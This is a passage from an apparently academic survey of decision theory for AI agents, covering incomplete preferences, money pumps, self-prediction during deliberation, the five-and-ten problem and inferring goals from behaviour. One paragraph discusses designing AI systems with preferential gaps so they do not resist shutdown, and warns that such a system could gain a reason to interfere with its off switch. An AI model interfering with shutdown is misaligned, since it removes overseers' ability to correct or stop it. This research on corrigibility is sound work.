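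The policy works in general if the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose it has turned down $X$ and now faces a choice between $Y$ and $Z$, where $Y$ is worse than $X$. The agent foresaw this choice and would have kept $X$ if both $Y$ and $Z$ were worse, so $Z$ is not worse than $X$. The policy therefore requires $Z$. This would go against the agent's preferences only if it preferred $Y$ to $Z$. But since it prefers $X$ to $Y$, by transitivity it would then also prefer $X$ to $Z$, which contradicts the fact that $Z$ is not worse than $X$. If the agent did not know which offers were coming, Thornley would blame a bad result on its ignorance, not its preferences.

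*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) develops the idea into a formal rule called *Dynamic Strong Maximality*. At each choice, the agent finds the still-available plans that its preferences permit, discards any that were worse than another plan at an earlier stage, and picks freely from the rest. Petersen calls an agent *unexploitable* if its preferences never force it into a certain loss. The agent is *opportunistic* if it also never takes a certain loss, or passes up a certain gain, when its preferences merely permit this.

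Petersen's proofs require only that no cycle of "at least as good as" comparisons contains a strict preference, so they need neither completeness nor full transitivity. If outcomes are certain, an agent that meets this condition is unexploitable even if it never looks ahead. An agent that plans ahead with the new rule is both unexploitable and opportunistic, even when outcomes are uncertain. If it plans by working backwards from its last choice, this result holds even where the chance of an event depends on what the agent will do afterwards, as when someone predicts its behaviour.

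The policy might slowly complete the agent's preferences. Suppose the agent trades A for B, believing this is the last offer, and then learns that it could trade B for A⁻. The policy makes it keep B, just as a preference for B over A⁻ would. After enough refusals like this, the agent might behave as if its preferences had no gaps. Petersen proved limits on this process for problems without chance events. If unexpected offers introduce no new options, the agent's choices stay as free as they were. If they do introduce new options, suppose that everything the agent might own falls into classes, such as eggs and albums, and that it can compare any two things in the same class but none in different classes. The agent then remains free to choose at least one option in each class, however many trades it makes.

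Thornley is interested in these gaps as a way to build AI systems that do not resist being switched off. If a system has a gap between shutting down earlier and shutting down later, a small advantage to shutting down later will not make the system prefer it. If experience closed the gap, the system could gain a reason to interfere with its off switch.

### The reply from sunk costs

Gustafsson objects that the policy treats a sunk cost as a reason. When the agent chooses between B and A⁻, it can no longer have A. Gustafsson assumes *Decision-Tree Separability*, the principle that what is rational at one point in a series of choices depends only on what the agent can still reach from there. The principle permits the agent to take A⁻ at the second offer. An agent that ends up with A⁻ should then regret the first trade, when it gave up something better. The first trade was also imprudent, because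 it could lead to A⁻ but not to anything the agent prefers to A.

Gustafsson then shows how a trader could exploit an agent that takes this precaution. Let A⁻⁻ be slightly worse than A⁻, and B⁻ slightly worse than B. Suppose the agent cannot compare any version of the egg with any version of the album. The agent owns A and knows that it will receive up to four offers, which stop as soon as it accepts one.

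| Offer in exchange for A | Possible results of refusing | Cautious agent's response |
|---|---|---|
| First: A⁻ | A⁻⁻ or B | Accepts |
| Second: A⁻⁻ | B | Accepts or refuses |
| Third: B | A or B⁻ | Accepts |
| Fourth: B⁻ | A | Accepts or refuses |

The agent reasons from the last offer to the first. It might accept B⁻ at the end, so refusing B at the third offer could leave it with something worse than B but nothing better, and it would therefore accept B. At the second offer it might accept or refuse, so refusing A⁻ at the first offer could leave it with A⁻⁻ but with nothing it prefers to A⁻. It therefore accepts A⁻ at once, although it could have kept A by refusing all four offers.

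Thornley's policy also defeats this scheme. The agent would not accept B⁻ after refusing B, or A⁻⁻ after refusing A⁻. It can refuse the first offer knowing that it will end up with A or B, neither of which is worse than A⁻. The argument for completeness thus works only against agents that disregard options they have turned down.

Separability is attractive as a principle of rationality, but some carefully designed agents violate it. The infra-Bayesian agent, for example, violated it to keep to its plan for betting on Ellsberg's urn. Gustafsson also asks what rationality requires and does not assume that anyone is likely to receive these series of offers, whereas the exploitation argument needs a prediction about capable agents. Agents selected for avoiding losses have no obvious reason to abandon a policy that prevents losses.

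### Contracts between utility functions

John Wentworth once defended incomplete preferences but changed his mind. Wentworth and Lorell argue in *Why Not Subagents?* that an agent with such preferences can do better by committing itself to more complete ones. Their example is two friends, John and David, who share a pizza and exchange it for another only if both prefer the new one. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any exchange of mushroom for anchovy, and David vetoes any exchange of anchovy for pepperoni, so they can get stuck with mushroom.

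They could agree that each will sometimes give up his veto, with the probabilities set so that they eat anchovy as often as before. With some invented figures for 100 evenings, the effect might be:

| | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni |
|---|---|---|---|
| John's utility | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| David's utility | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Evenings without the contract | 30 | 40 | 30 |
| Evenings with the contract | 10 | 40 | 50 |

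John's average rises from 1.9 to 2.1 and David's from 2.1 to 2.3. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that incomplete preferences are unstable whenever they have the structure of the egg and the album, where the agent prefers one option to another but cannot compare either with a third. They acknowledge that the friends in their example plan ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade, and that friends who expected different offers might not agree on terms.

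An agent that plans its whole series of trades by Petersen's rule would already have taken any such gain it could foresee, so its plan may look like expected utility maximisation. If the agent can randomise between plans, the geometry of the complete class theorem applies again, with utility functions in place of states, and every undominated plan maximises some weighted average $wu_1+(1-w)u_2$. For the egg and the album, this average is $2+w$ for A, $1+w$ for A⁻ and $3-2w$ for B, so A⁻ is never the best choice. An agent acts as if $w$ were at least 1/3 if it keeps A, and at most 1/3 if it takes B and keeps it.

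Wentworth and Lorell are therefore right that avoiding waste makes an agent's behavior fit expected utility within a problem it fully foresees. But avoiding waste does not determine $w$, and the agent may act on a different value in a new choice between an egg and an album. An observer who knows only that the agent avoids waste can predict that it won't end up with the scratched egg, but not which of the other two it will choose.

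### Do capable agents avoid exploitation?

The premise that capable agents are not exploitable has some intuitive support, because developers will work hard to make AI systems competent and will discard those that perform badly. Bales accepts that this will remove some exploitable behaviour but doubts that it will remove all of it.

Company boards operate under strong competitive pressure, yet many decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences. If Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X, the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, even though each member's preferences may be consistent. Boards still vote, presumably because the cycles rarely hurt them or because voting has other advantages. Greater intelligence may not make preferences more consistent either. Some animals come closer to satisfying the axioms than people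 do, perhaps because a mind that draws finer distinctions has more preferences to keep consistent.

An exploiter would need to know the agent's preferences, want to take advantage of them and control the goods in question. Someone in that position could often use lies, threats or better knowledge of the market instead, which also work on perfectly consistent agents. Consistency also takes effort and computing power that could improve the agent in other ways. Bales adds a further drawback for an AI system designing its own successor. If the system prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a consistent successor must lack one of these preferences. If the successor prefers A to C, it will pay to replace C with A, which its designer considers a change for the worse.

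Bales concludes that the drawbacks of full immunity to exploitation probably outweigh its benefits. A weaker claim still stands, which is that development will push AI systems towards expected utility maximisation, most strongly in situations that they often meet and that carry a serious danger of exploitation.

Even the full conclusion would predict nothing unless we knew something about the agent's utility function, because any behaviour fits some utility function. Bales suggests constraining the function by studying how developers train current systems, or by assuming that capable agents have fairly simple goals. This knowledge might be enough to make most of the predictions without the rest of the theory.

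Bales therefore recommends *pluralism* about models. A forecaster would use expected utility theory alongside looser ideas of goal-directedness, game theory for dealings between agents, and predictive models from cognitive science. These models can make conflicting predictions, and pluralism provides no rule for choosing which model to use. But a forecaster who compares them at least learns which predictions depend on the choice of model.

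### Pressure towards coherence

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues that these arguments can matter without a theorem. Inconsistency gives an agent a reason to reform itself and its makers a reason to correct it, and more consistent competitors may displace it. These pressures make some behaviour more likely even if they rule nothing out.

An agent still faces this pressure when an outsider could rationalise its behaviour, because the pressure depends on the agent's actual preferences. Grace imagines an assistant that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to $7 to add morning classes, and then saves $1 by agreeing that the owner will go only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 for a membership that excludes mornings. The assistant would be consistent if it wanted exactly this sequence, but if it wants a good membership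 at a low price, it has wasted money and has a reason to change how it chooses.

Grace expects an agent that reforms its preferences to remain much as it was, with less internal conflict. An agent with no fixed view about whether a red ball was worth ten blue balls or fifteen would be more likely to settle on twelve than to acquire some strange new desire. It would then waste less and pursue its goals more effectively.

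Thornley's policy offers this agent another remedy. Without a remedy, the agent might trade fifteen blue balls for a red one and later trade the red one for ten blue. It could prevent this loss by fixing a rate of twelve blue balls per red one, or it could keep its range of acceptable rates, remember that it once turned down fifteen, and refuse the ten. Since both remedies prevent the loss, the pressure to avoid waste does not by itself favour the fixed rate. A fixed rate requires no memory of past offers, so it could be less demanding for an agent that trades constantly, while an agent that rarely trades may find it easier to remember a few refusals than to settle every comparison in advance.

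Grace admits that nobody knows how strong the pressure is. People still violate independence in Allais's choices after hundreds of thousands of years of biological and cultural evolution. A defender of expected utility can answer that prediction requires only approximate coherence. Suppose an agent with a preferential gap in the box problem values the safe payment at 3.9 by one of its utility functions and 4.1 by the other. It will open the box if the probability of a prize is above 0.41 and take the payment if it is below 0.39, so a theorist who assumed a value of 4 would seldom be wrong. If the two values were 3 and 6, the theorist could not reliably predict the agent's choice when the probability was between 0.3 and 0.6. Small errors can also do more harm in an agent that can rewrite itself, where Tětek and colleagues proved that they may compound.

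### Evidence that would decide the question

Experimenters could measure the width of an agent's preferential gaps. They could offer a choice between the egg and the album in many separate trials, adding a little more money to the egg each round. An indifferent agent would choose the egg as soon as any money came with it. A careless maximiser would choose it gradually more often as the sum grew. An agent with a gap might keep choosing either one until the sum was large.

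Economists have looked for similar evidence about people. In *Identification of Incomplete Preferences*, Beresteanu and Rigotti (2025) give each option an upper and a lower utility, so a consumer may be unable to compare two options. They show that data on a population's choices can be enough to reject the hypothesis that everyone has complete preferences. The test requires an instrumental variable, roughly a factor that varies across people independently of their preferences. They apply their methods to Ohio's 2018 midterm elections.

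A different experiment would test for a policy like Thornley's. Experimenters could offer two copies of an AI system a choice between B and A⁻, after one copy had given up A and the other had never owned it. An expected utility maximiser that cared only about what it ended up with would choose the same way in both cases. A system with a gap and the policy would always choose B after giving up A, but might choose A⁻ if it had never owned A. A system with a gap and no policy would sometimes choose A⁻ in both cases, so it would sometimes suffer the loss.

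Repeating both experiments during training would show how pressure to avoid losses changes an agent. If the gaps narrowed as the losses disappeared, expected utility would become a better approximation as systems improved, as Grace's argument suggests. If the gaps stayed wide as the losses disappeared, the systems would have learned to avoid exploitation while keeping incomplete preferences, and a single utility function would give false predictions about choices they had not yet faced.

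## Can a deliberating agent hold beliefs about its own choice?

So far the case against a single utility function has concerned an agent's preferences. A separate dispute concerns the beliefs it uses to choose. The embedded agents described earlier have a self-model that gives a probability to each act they might perform next. Several philosophers think an agent should have no such probabilities while it is deciding what to do.

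### The crowding-out thesis

Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, argues that agents cannot predict a choice while they are deliberating about it. On his view, someone choosing between red and white wine can predict what a friend will order, or what they themselves will order next week, but not the choice they are making now. Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, distinguishes two versions of the thesis. The weak version holds that a deliberating agent gives none of its options a probability of 0 or 1, and the strong version holds that it gives them no probabilities at all.

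The strong thesis also affects beliefs about anything linked to the act. Suppose a predictor fills a box with probability 0.9 if the agent will take only that box, and with probability 0.1 if it will take a second box as well. If the agent thinks the box is full with probability 0.7, its probability $p$ for taking only that box must satisfy

$$0.9p+0.1(1-p)=0.7,$$

so $p$ is 0.75. An agent with no probability for its own act therefore can't have one for the box being full either.

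Under the strong thesis, an embedded Bayesian agent could not hold its mixture over universes, because every universe includes the act the agent is now considering. But Levi allows an agent to predict its later choices, so the distractible agent in the box problem may still take account of its 80 per cent chance of following through. An agent could also keep probabilities that are conditional on its own act. In the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, the agent cooperated because it thought that if it cooperated, the other player would do so with probability 3/4. It could hold that belief without any view about how likely it was to cooperate. The thesis is therefore a bigger problem for how embedded agents form beliefs than for their reasons for acting.

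### A bet on one's own act

Decision theorists often measure a belief by the highest price a person would pay for a bet. Someone who gives rain a probability of 0.4 should pay up to 1.2 for a ticket that pays 3 if it rains. Spohn (1977) argued in *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model* that this method fails when the bet is on one's own act.

Suppose an agent values act A at 10 and act B at 9, and someone offers it a ticket that pays 3 if it does B. If it buys the ticket for a price $c$ and does B, it ends up with $12-c$. If it refuses, it can do A and get 10. It will therefore pay up to 2, even if it was almost sure before the offer that it would do A. Treating this price as a measure of belief would imply a probability of 2/3 for B, and a different prize would imply a different probability.

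| Prize for doing B | Most the agent will pay | Price divided by prize |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| 10 | 9 | 9/10 |

The price depends only on how much the agent needs to gain before B becomes better than A, so it reveals the agent's preferences but not any belief about what it will do.

Levi considers a ticket that pays 3 if the agent does A, the better of two acts. The agent can collect by doing A, so it should pay any price up to 3 for the ticket. If its probability for A is the highest price it should pay divided by the prize, it must be certain that it will do A. But Levi also holds that an agent cannot choose an option it is certain it won't take, so it cannot choose B, the worse act. The same reasoning removes every inferior option from every choice, leaving principles of rational choice with nothing to rule out. Levi avoids this result by denying that the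 agent should have probabilities for its options. He claims only that such probabilities are useless if they cannot help to determine the expected value of anything, not that they are incoherent.

Spohn reaches a similar conclusion without appealing to bets. An agent picks the act it likes best, so the probability of that act plays no part in the decision. People do say things like "It's very unlikely that I'll wear shorts outdoors next winter", but Spohn takes this to be a prediction about circumstances. The speaker doubts that the weather will be warm enough, or that anyone will offer them 1,000 marks to do it.

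### Belief without a betting price

Rabinowicz points out that the argument about the ticket on B assumes the agent is certain that it will do B after buying the ticket. If there were a 0.2 chance that it would do A anyway, the ticket would be worth only 1.6. The assumption therefore requires the agent to predict its own choice with certainty, which even the weak thesis forbids. Levi replies that a deliberating agent chooses the ticket and the act together, and controls both, so it cannot doubt that the act will follow.

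Another reply, which doesn't depend on this point, is that offering a bet changes the belief the bet is supposed to measure. In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but he would be much less confident if a million dollars depended on it. The bet would measure his current confidence poorly, but he still has it. Hájek and Rabinowicz conclude that we should stop identifying probabilities with betting prices, at least in cases like these.

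Rabinowicz also describes an arrangement that would avoid the problem, in which the agent agrees to trade a ticket at a fixed price $c$ before it knows whether it will be the buyer or the seller. The deal then gives it no new reason to do either act. If it gives B a probability of 0.1 and the ticket pays 3, the buyer gains $0.3-c$ on average and the seller gains $c-0.3$. An agent that knows nothing about which side it will be on, and judges by the worst case, will agree only if the price is 0.3. Rabinowicz concedes that such complete ignorance is rare, so the method would seldom work in practice. But it connects a probability for one's own act with a possible choice, which Spohn had thought impossible.

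Hájek also argues, against Levi, that a rational agent need not be certain that it will choose rationally. Even if it is certain, it may take time to work out which option is rational, and until then it can regard several options as possible. This matters for any agent with limited computing power, since an agent that saw the best option at once would not need to deliberate.

The strong thesis also has awkward consequences for learning. Suppose that in the afternoon you give yourself a probability of 1/2 of ordering red wine. When you start to deliberate at seven o'clock, that probability disappears, although you have learned nothing that counts against it. Hájek objects that beliefs should change in response to evidence.

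Rabinowicz suggests that an agent's probabilities for its own acts can save effort, because the agent need not think hard about an unattractive option it is unlikely to take. Hájek cites Brian Skyrms's theory, in which deliberation largely consists of revising these probabilities. The agent raises its probability for options that look better than its present state of indecision, recalculates their expected utilities, and repeats this until it settles. Self-AIXI also uses these probabilities to improve its self-model, by comparing its acts with what it predicted.

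Joyce (2002), in *Levi on causal decision theory*, agrees with Spohn that an agent's beliefs about its own decision never justify an act. "I will probably do A, so I should do A" is bad reasoning. But Joyce thinks these beliefs help to cause the act, because they can be self-fulfilling. As A comes to look better, the agent becomes more confident that it will decide on A, and when it is certain, it has decided. This growing confidence is itself evidence, so the agent may set aside earlier evidence about what it was likely to do.

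### What counts as a belief

Liu and Price (2019) argue in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* that Joyce and Levi disagree mainly about words. If a credence is a disposition to accept certain gambles, as the philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed, an agent has no credence about the act it is choosing, for the reason the ticket example illustrates. Joyce uses "belief" more broadly, so forming an intention includes forming a belief about what one will do. Yet both Joyce and Levi accept that people don't decide what to do by studying evidence about themselves.

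In *Heart of DARCness*, Liu and Price (2019) imagine a hotel owner who asks a guest, "Will you have toast, and do you expect to order toast today?" Asking what the guest expects adds nothing, because the guest can answer only by deciding. But if the guest carries a phone that predicts breakfast orders from past ones, and guest and phone together count as an agent, that agent has a probability for its choice while it is still choosing. Liu and Price prefer to reserve "agent" for whatever takes responsibility for the decision, which excludes the phone, but they accept that the word can also be used more broadly.

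A theory that covers machines needs the broader meaning of "credence". One part of a program can forecast what the program will do next while another part chooses, and the program will behave the same way whether or not we call the forecast a credence. The crowding-out thesis therefore doesn't rule out agents with self-models.

The thesis is more convincing as advice to someone making a decision. Vavova, in *Deliberation and prediction*, discusses a person who wants to run a marathon but has kept only 30 per cent of past exercise resolutions. In another version, the runner has perfect discipline but can enter only by winning a lottery with a 30 per cent chance of success. A bookmaker should offer the same odds in both cases. But the undisciplined runner would be wrong to treat training like a lottery, because whether to keep training is up to them, and treating failure as a matter of luck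 might help cause it. Vavova adds that the runner should still use their record in planning, for instance by arranging support for the difficult weeks.

A theorist predicting what agents will do is in the bookmaker's position, and neither Levi nor Spohn objects to such predictions. A limit on the theorist's predictions would require a different claim, that nobody can always predict what an agent will do if it is free to choose, even with full information about the agent and its situation and even if it doesn't choose at random. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) separates this claim from Levi and Spohn's crowding-out thesis, which could be true even if the claim were false.

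### Acts and states in one domain

The mathematical framework also determines whether an agent can represent beliefs about its own acts. In Savage's framework, only states of the world have probabilities. "The box is full" has a probability, but "I open the box" does not, so Savage's agent automatically complies with the strong thesis.

In the framework of Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, both sentences express propositions in a single domain, along with propositions about what the agent will believe tomorrow. Each proposition $X$ that the agent thinks possible has a probability $P(X)$ and a *desirability* $V(X)$, which is roughly how welcome the news that $X$ is true would be. For two propositions that cannot both be true,

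$$V(X\text{ or }Y)=\frac{P(X)V(X)+P(Y)V(Y)}{P(X)+P(Y)}.$$

In the box problem, opening the box without looking has a desirability of 5, and taking the safe payment has a desirability of 4. If the agent cannot look and gives opening a probability of 0.8, then "I will open the box or take the payment" has a desirability of 4.8. Anyone who knows these three desirabilities can work out the agent's probability for its own act without offering it a bet.

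No choice would reveal the figure of 4.8, though, because the agent cannot choose "open or take the payment" without choosing one of the two. The method works only if a preference is a judgement rather than a disposition to choose. Spohn rejects Jeffrey's framework because it assigns probabilities to acts, and accepts that without those probabilities such combinations of acts have no expected utility.

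Supporters of *subjective naturalism*, a position set out in 2025, prefer the Jeffrey–Bolker framework for agents that regard themselves as part of nature. They want a framework to meet two requirements:

- *Richness*: it can represent every proposition the agent can consider, including propositions about the agent's own acts.
- *Austerity*: it leaves out anything the agent is certain cannot happen.

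Savage's framework assigns no probabilities to acts, and it requires the agent to rank acts that nobody could perform. A Jeffrey–Bolker agent can leave such acts out of its domain.

These requirements cover how a theory describes beliefs and desires, and they do not determine a rule of choice. A Jeffrey–Bolker agent can follow evidential decision theory, as Jeffrey's original agent did, or a causal theory that changes how the agent evaluates each act. Subjective naturalism therefore does not determine whether the twins should cooperate.

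Levi's main objection is that a single domain is unacceptable if deliberation crowds out prediction. He also denies that Savage treated acts and states as different kinds of thing. What a person orders at dinner is an act when they are reading the menu, but it may be a state when they decide that morning how much money to carry. On this reading, Savage only restricts which probabilities an agent may use in a particular choice, and an agent that is part of nature could accept that restriction.

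Another difficulty is that the framework doesn't distinguish what the agent controls from what it doesn't. It treats "I open the box" and "it rains" alike, as propositions with probabilities. At least one supporter of subjective naturalism accepts that representing control will require something more. The framework also leaves probabilities less definite than Savage's does, because several pairings of probability and desirability fit the same preferences unless desirability has neither an upper nor a lower limit.

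Spohn favours an intermediate model by the economist Peter Fishburn, in which acts have no probabilities but each act has its own probability distribution over consequences. This model is enough for the twins case, since it can include the 3/4 chance that the other player cooperates if the agent does. A deliberator may therefore need nothing more, but a theory of how agents learn about themselves also needs probabilities for acts, because such an agent has to compare what it does with what it expected to do.

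### The five-and-ten problem

But under austerity, an agent that becomes certain it won't perform some act can no longer evaluate that act, because the act leaves the agent's domain. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this danger in *Embedded Agency* with an agent choosing between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill.

The agent knows its own program, which searches for a proof of a statement of the form "If I take the five, I get $x$, and if I take the ten, I get $y$." If it finds one in which $x$ is greater than $y$, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten. But in ordinary logic, "if P, then Q" is true whenever P is false, so if the agent is going to take the five, the statement "if I take the ten, I get nothing" is true.

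Let $S$ be the statement "If I take the five, I get 5, and if I take the ten, I get 0." The agent can reason as follows:

1. If $S$ has a proof, the program will find it and take the five.
2. Taking the five makes $S$ true, because the agent gets 5 and the part about the ten is true by default.
3. So if $S$ has a proof, $S$ is true.

Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, implies that any formal system of the relevant kind that can prove step 3 can also prove $S$. Given enough time, the program finds this proof and takes the five, which is the worse choice, even though it has proved nothing false.

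If an agent that uses probabilities is certain that it will take the five, its probability of getting 10 given that it takes the ten is undefined, because calculating it requires the division by zero mentioned at the outset. A program that treats undefined values as zero will take the five, confirming its prediction.

The problem has little bearing on advice, since people know without decision theory that ten dollars is better than five. It matters for a general theory because "the agent performs the act with the highest expected utility, given its beliefs" makes no prediction when one of the expected utilities is undefined. Savage's framework avoids the problem by defining what an act yields in each state without using the probability of the act. Hájek prefers to treat conditional probabilities as basic, so that an agent can be certain it won't take the ten and still believe that taking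 it would yield 10. But the rules of probability would equally allow the agent to believe that taking it would yield nothing.

Meulemans and colleagues deal with the problem by requiring a *grain of uncertainty*: the agent's mixture of universes must give every act a positive probability after every history, so the agent never divides by zero. This condition is close to the weak crowding-out thesis, since it forbids certainty about the act under consideration. But it is incompatible with the strong thesis, because it requires the agent to have a probability for every act.

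If an agent gives an act a positive probability, the act's expected value is defined, but it may still be wrong. Suppose the agent gives taking the ten a probability of 0.001, of which 0.0009 comes from universes in which it takes the bill normally and gets 10, and 0.0001 from universes in which a fault moves its arm and it drops the bill. Given that it takes the ten, it expects 9, so it takes the ten despite having thought this very unlikely. If these two probabilities were swapped, it would expect only 1, so it would take the five and never discover its mistake.

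Learning does not necessarily remove this problem. By Meulemans and colleagues' convergence theorem, an agent that always takes the five will assign a probability ever closer to zero to taking the ten. Its self-model becomes more accurate, but its estimate of what taking the ten would yield depends on universes to which it gives less and less weight.

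## Can behaviour show which procedure an agent uses?

An observer who sees an agent take a five-dollar bill instead of a ten every day can explain the choice in several ways. The agent may like fives, it may believe that the ten would bring it nothing, or it may follow a rule that does not compare the options. Seeing the same choice again does not show which explanation is right. For some pairs of explanations, no observation would, because agents that follow different procedures can behave identically.

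### Three translations

The first translation extends the trick of giving a utility of 1 to whatever the agent did. For any policy $\pi_0$ that always prescribes a definite act, give the agent a score at each step $t$:

$$u_t=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } a_k=\pi_0(h_k)\text{ for every } k\le t,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

An agent that follows $\pi_0$ scores 1 at every step, and no other policy can do better. The score depends on all earlier acts because otherwise the agent might gain from a single departure from $\pi_0$ that kept it running longer. By this measure, even a robot arm that twitches on a fixed schedule is a perfect maximiser. But we need to know the whole policy to write down the function, so we learn nothing new from it about what the agent will do.

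The same translation applies to the agent in the money-pump argument, which pays to swap A for B, B for C and C for A on successive days. This agent maximises a utility function that favours B on the first day, C on the second and A on the third. To say that it wastes money, we have to assume that its utility depends on what it owns and not on the date.

The second translation turns reinforcement learners into active inference agents. Da Costa and colleagues hold that this is possible for any learner that meets their assumptions, given suitable predictions and preferences. They also translate in the other direction. In their maze, a reward maximiser behaves like the active inference agent once they charge it $1 for staying in the middle and count the possible loss as $1,001 instead of $1,000. They dislike this solution because nothing determines whether the loss should count as $1,001 or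 $1,005, and in a more complex environment the choice could change the agent's behaviour. Translating learners into active inference agents has a similar weakness, since the preferences attributed to a learner may have little to do with the reward its designers chose.

The third translation removes the self-model. An embedded agent that computes a best response uses one set of predictions, $\rho(x\mid h,a)$, for what it will observe after each act. Meulemans and colleagues point out that a decoupled agent could be certain that $\rho$ describes its environment, and would then make the same choices. In the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, the embedded agent thought the other player would cooperate with probability 3/4 if the agent itself cooperated and 1/4 if it defected, because the two might be copies. The decoupled agent assigns the same probabilities but believes that its act affects what the other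 player does.

Meulemans and colleagues show that a more natural translation does not work in general. It splits each universe into a policy and an environment and keeps only the environments. If each universe specifies what both players do, this translation makes the agent defect, as causal decision theory would. Even the exact translation fails for agents that explore by picking a hypothesis at random and acting on it. An embedded agent that thinks there is an even chance of facing a copy would cooperate about half the time, but its translated counterpart would always cooperate because it has only one hypothesis.

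### Limits on the utility function

Expected utility theory therefore predicts nothing until a theorist limits which utility functions an agent may have, for example by favouring simple ones. Suppose the shopkeeper's choices about the umbrella rack over 365 mornings fit a rule that takes 10 bits to write down. There are $2^{365}$ possible sequences of choices, and 10-bit rules can produce at most 1,024 of them, so the fit is very unlikely to be a coincidence. The rule also predicts what the shopkeeper will do the next morning. A utility function that just lists the 365 choices fits them equally well but gives no prediction for the next morning.

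*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* turns a limit of this kind into a measurement:

$$G(\pi_0)=\frac{P(\pi_0\mid\text{near-optimal for a random sparse reward})}{P(\pi_0\mid\text{random policy})}.$$

In the paper's simplest experiment, a classifier learned to tell optimal policies from random ones in 10,000 small environments, each with ten states and four acts. The most useful clue was how often a policy stayed in the same state, because policies with a goal seldom did. Each act in these environments had only one possible result, so expected utility, Buchak's rule and worst-case planning would all have chosen equally good policies. The measure may detect that an agent has a goal, but in such environments it can't detect how the agent handles uncertainty.

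### Goals and planners

Researchers in *inverse reinforcement learning* try to work out an agent's reward function from its behaviour. They usually assume that the agent chooses well, apart from some random error. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer can infer without this assumption.

Armstrong and Mindermann represent an agent by a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $p$, which turns reward functions into policies. The planner contains all the agent's skill and biases. A pair $(p,R)$ is compatible with the observed policy $\pi$ if $p(R)=\pi$. They assume that the observer already knows the complete policy, to give it every advantage.

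Every reward function is then compatible with every policy. The proof takes one line, since some planner produces $\pi$ whatever reward function it receives. Results like this usually lose their force once we prefer simple explanations to complicated ones, but here simplicity does not help. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that produces it. No compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy itself, because a short program can recover the policy from the pair by applying $p$ to $R$. Three absurd pairs come close to this minimum:

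| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Follow $\pi$, whatever the reward | 0 for everything |
| Choose the act with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the act $\pi$ prescribes, 0 for any other |
| Choose the act with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the act $\pi$ prescribes, 0 for any other |

The second pair is essentially the translation, described above, of a policy into a utility function. A sensible explanation, such as that someone wants to be healthy but finds cake hard to resist, probably takes a longer program. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument for this, which is not a proof, is that a full account of a person would have to state the size of every bias. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts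 as a bias. When Slovic and Tversky asked people in 1974 which of Allais's choices were rational, their answers differed, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

Even if the sensible pair of planner and reward function were simple, another pair would be about as simple. It reverses the sign of the reward function and uses a planner that treats every reward as a penalty. The two changes cancel out, so the policy stays the same. An agent that takes the safe payment only when it is above 5 may be maximising its average payoff, or it may be trying to minimise that payoff and always choosing the worst option for that goal.

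The length of a program depends on the programming language, and in a language designed for the purpose, the sensible pair could be a single symbol. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, and limit their claim to languages that can express basic operations such as negation briefly. A suitable language would solve the problem, but choosing it requires knowing which pair is sensible.

*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares such pairs to two scientific theories that make identical predictions. No data will change their relative probability, and someone who only wants predictions can use either. But someone who wants to help the agent has to choose, since satisfying the reversed reward function would mean working against the agent. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem that, whatever a helper does, some reward function compatible with the behaviour makes the helper's regret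 at least half the worst possible regret.

### What a fixed procedure leaves open

If a theorist fixes the planner, the remaining uncertainty about goals has definite limits. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) treats a procedure as a function from reward functions to policies, and describes what behaviour leaves open by the set of changes to the reward that do not alter the policy. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives this set for a standard model in which an agent usually, but not always, picks the better act. The observer can add

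$$\Phi(z)-\gamma\,\mathbb E[\Phi(z')\mid z,a]$$

to the reward for any bounded function $\Phi$ of the state, where $z'$ is the next state and $\gamma$ the discount. Whatever the agent gains on reaching a state, it has already paid for, on average and with the discount, one step earlier. Only the starting state's bonus is left over, and no choice of policy affects that.

More data from the same environment cannot remove this uncertainty, but data from several environments can reduce it, according to work discussed in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024). Armstrong and Mindermann's problem is harder because the observer has to learn both the procedure and the reward from the same data.

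An observer who knows an agent's procedure and goal may still be unable to predict what it will do, because that also depends on its beliefs. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes a medical AI that chooses between two treatments to maximise its success rate. It knows the exact success rates for its current patients, which are 40 per cent for treatment 0 and 60 per cent for treatment 1. Hospitals then want to use it for patients who also take a drug that sets their blood pressure to a level found in only two in five of the original patients.

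| The AI's model | Treatment 0 with the drug | Treatment 1 with the drug |
|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 80% |
| Second | 80% | 40% |

Both models fit everything the AI did and saw before. An observer can prove only that the AI expects treatment 1's success rate to be between 40 percentage points lower and 80 percentage points higher than treatment 0's, a range too wide to rule out either choice. Bellot and colleagues show that the range is narrower if the new condition was already common among the original patients. They also prove that an observer cannot tell from behaviour alone whether an AI believes its decisions are fair or harmful.

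### A threshold test

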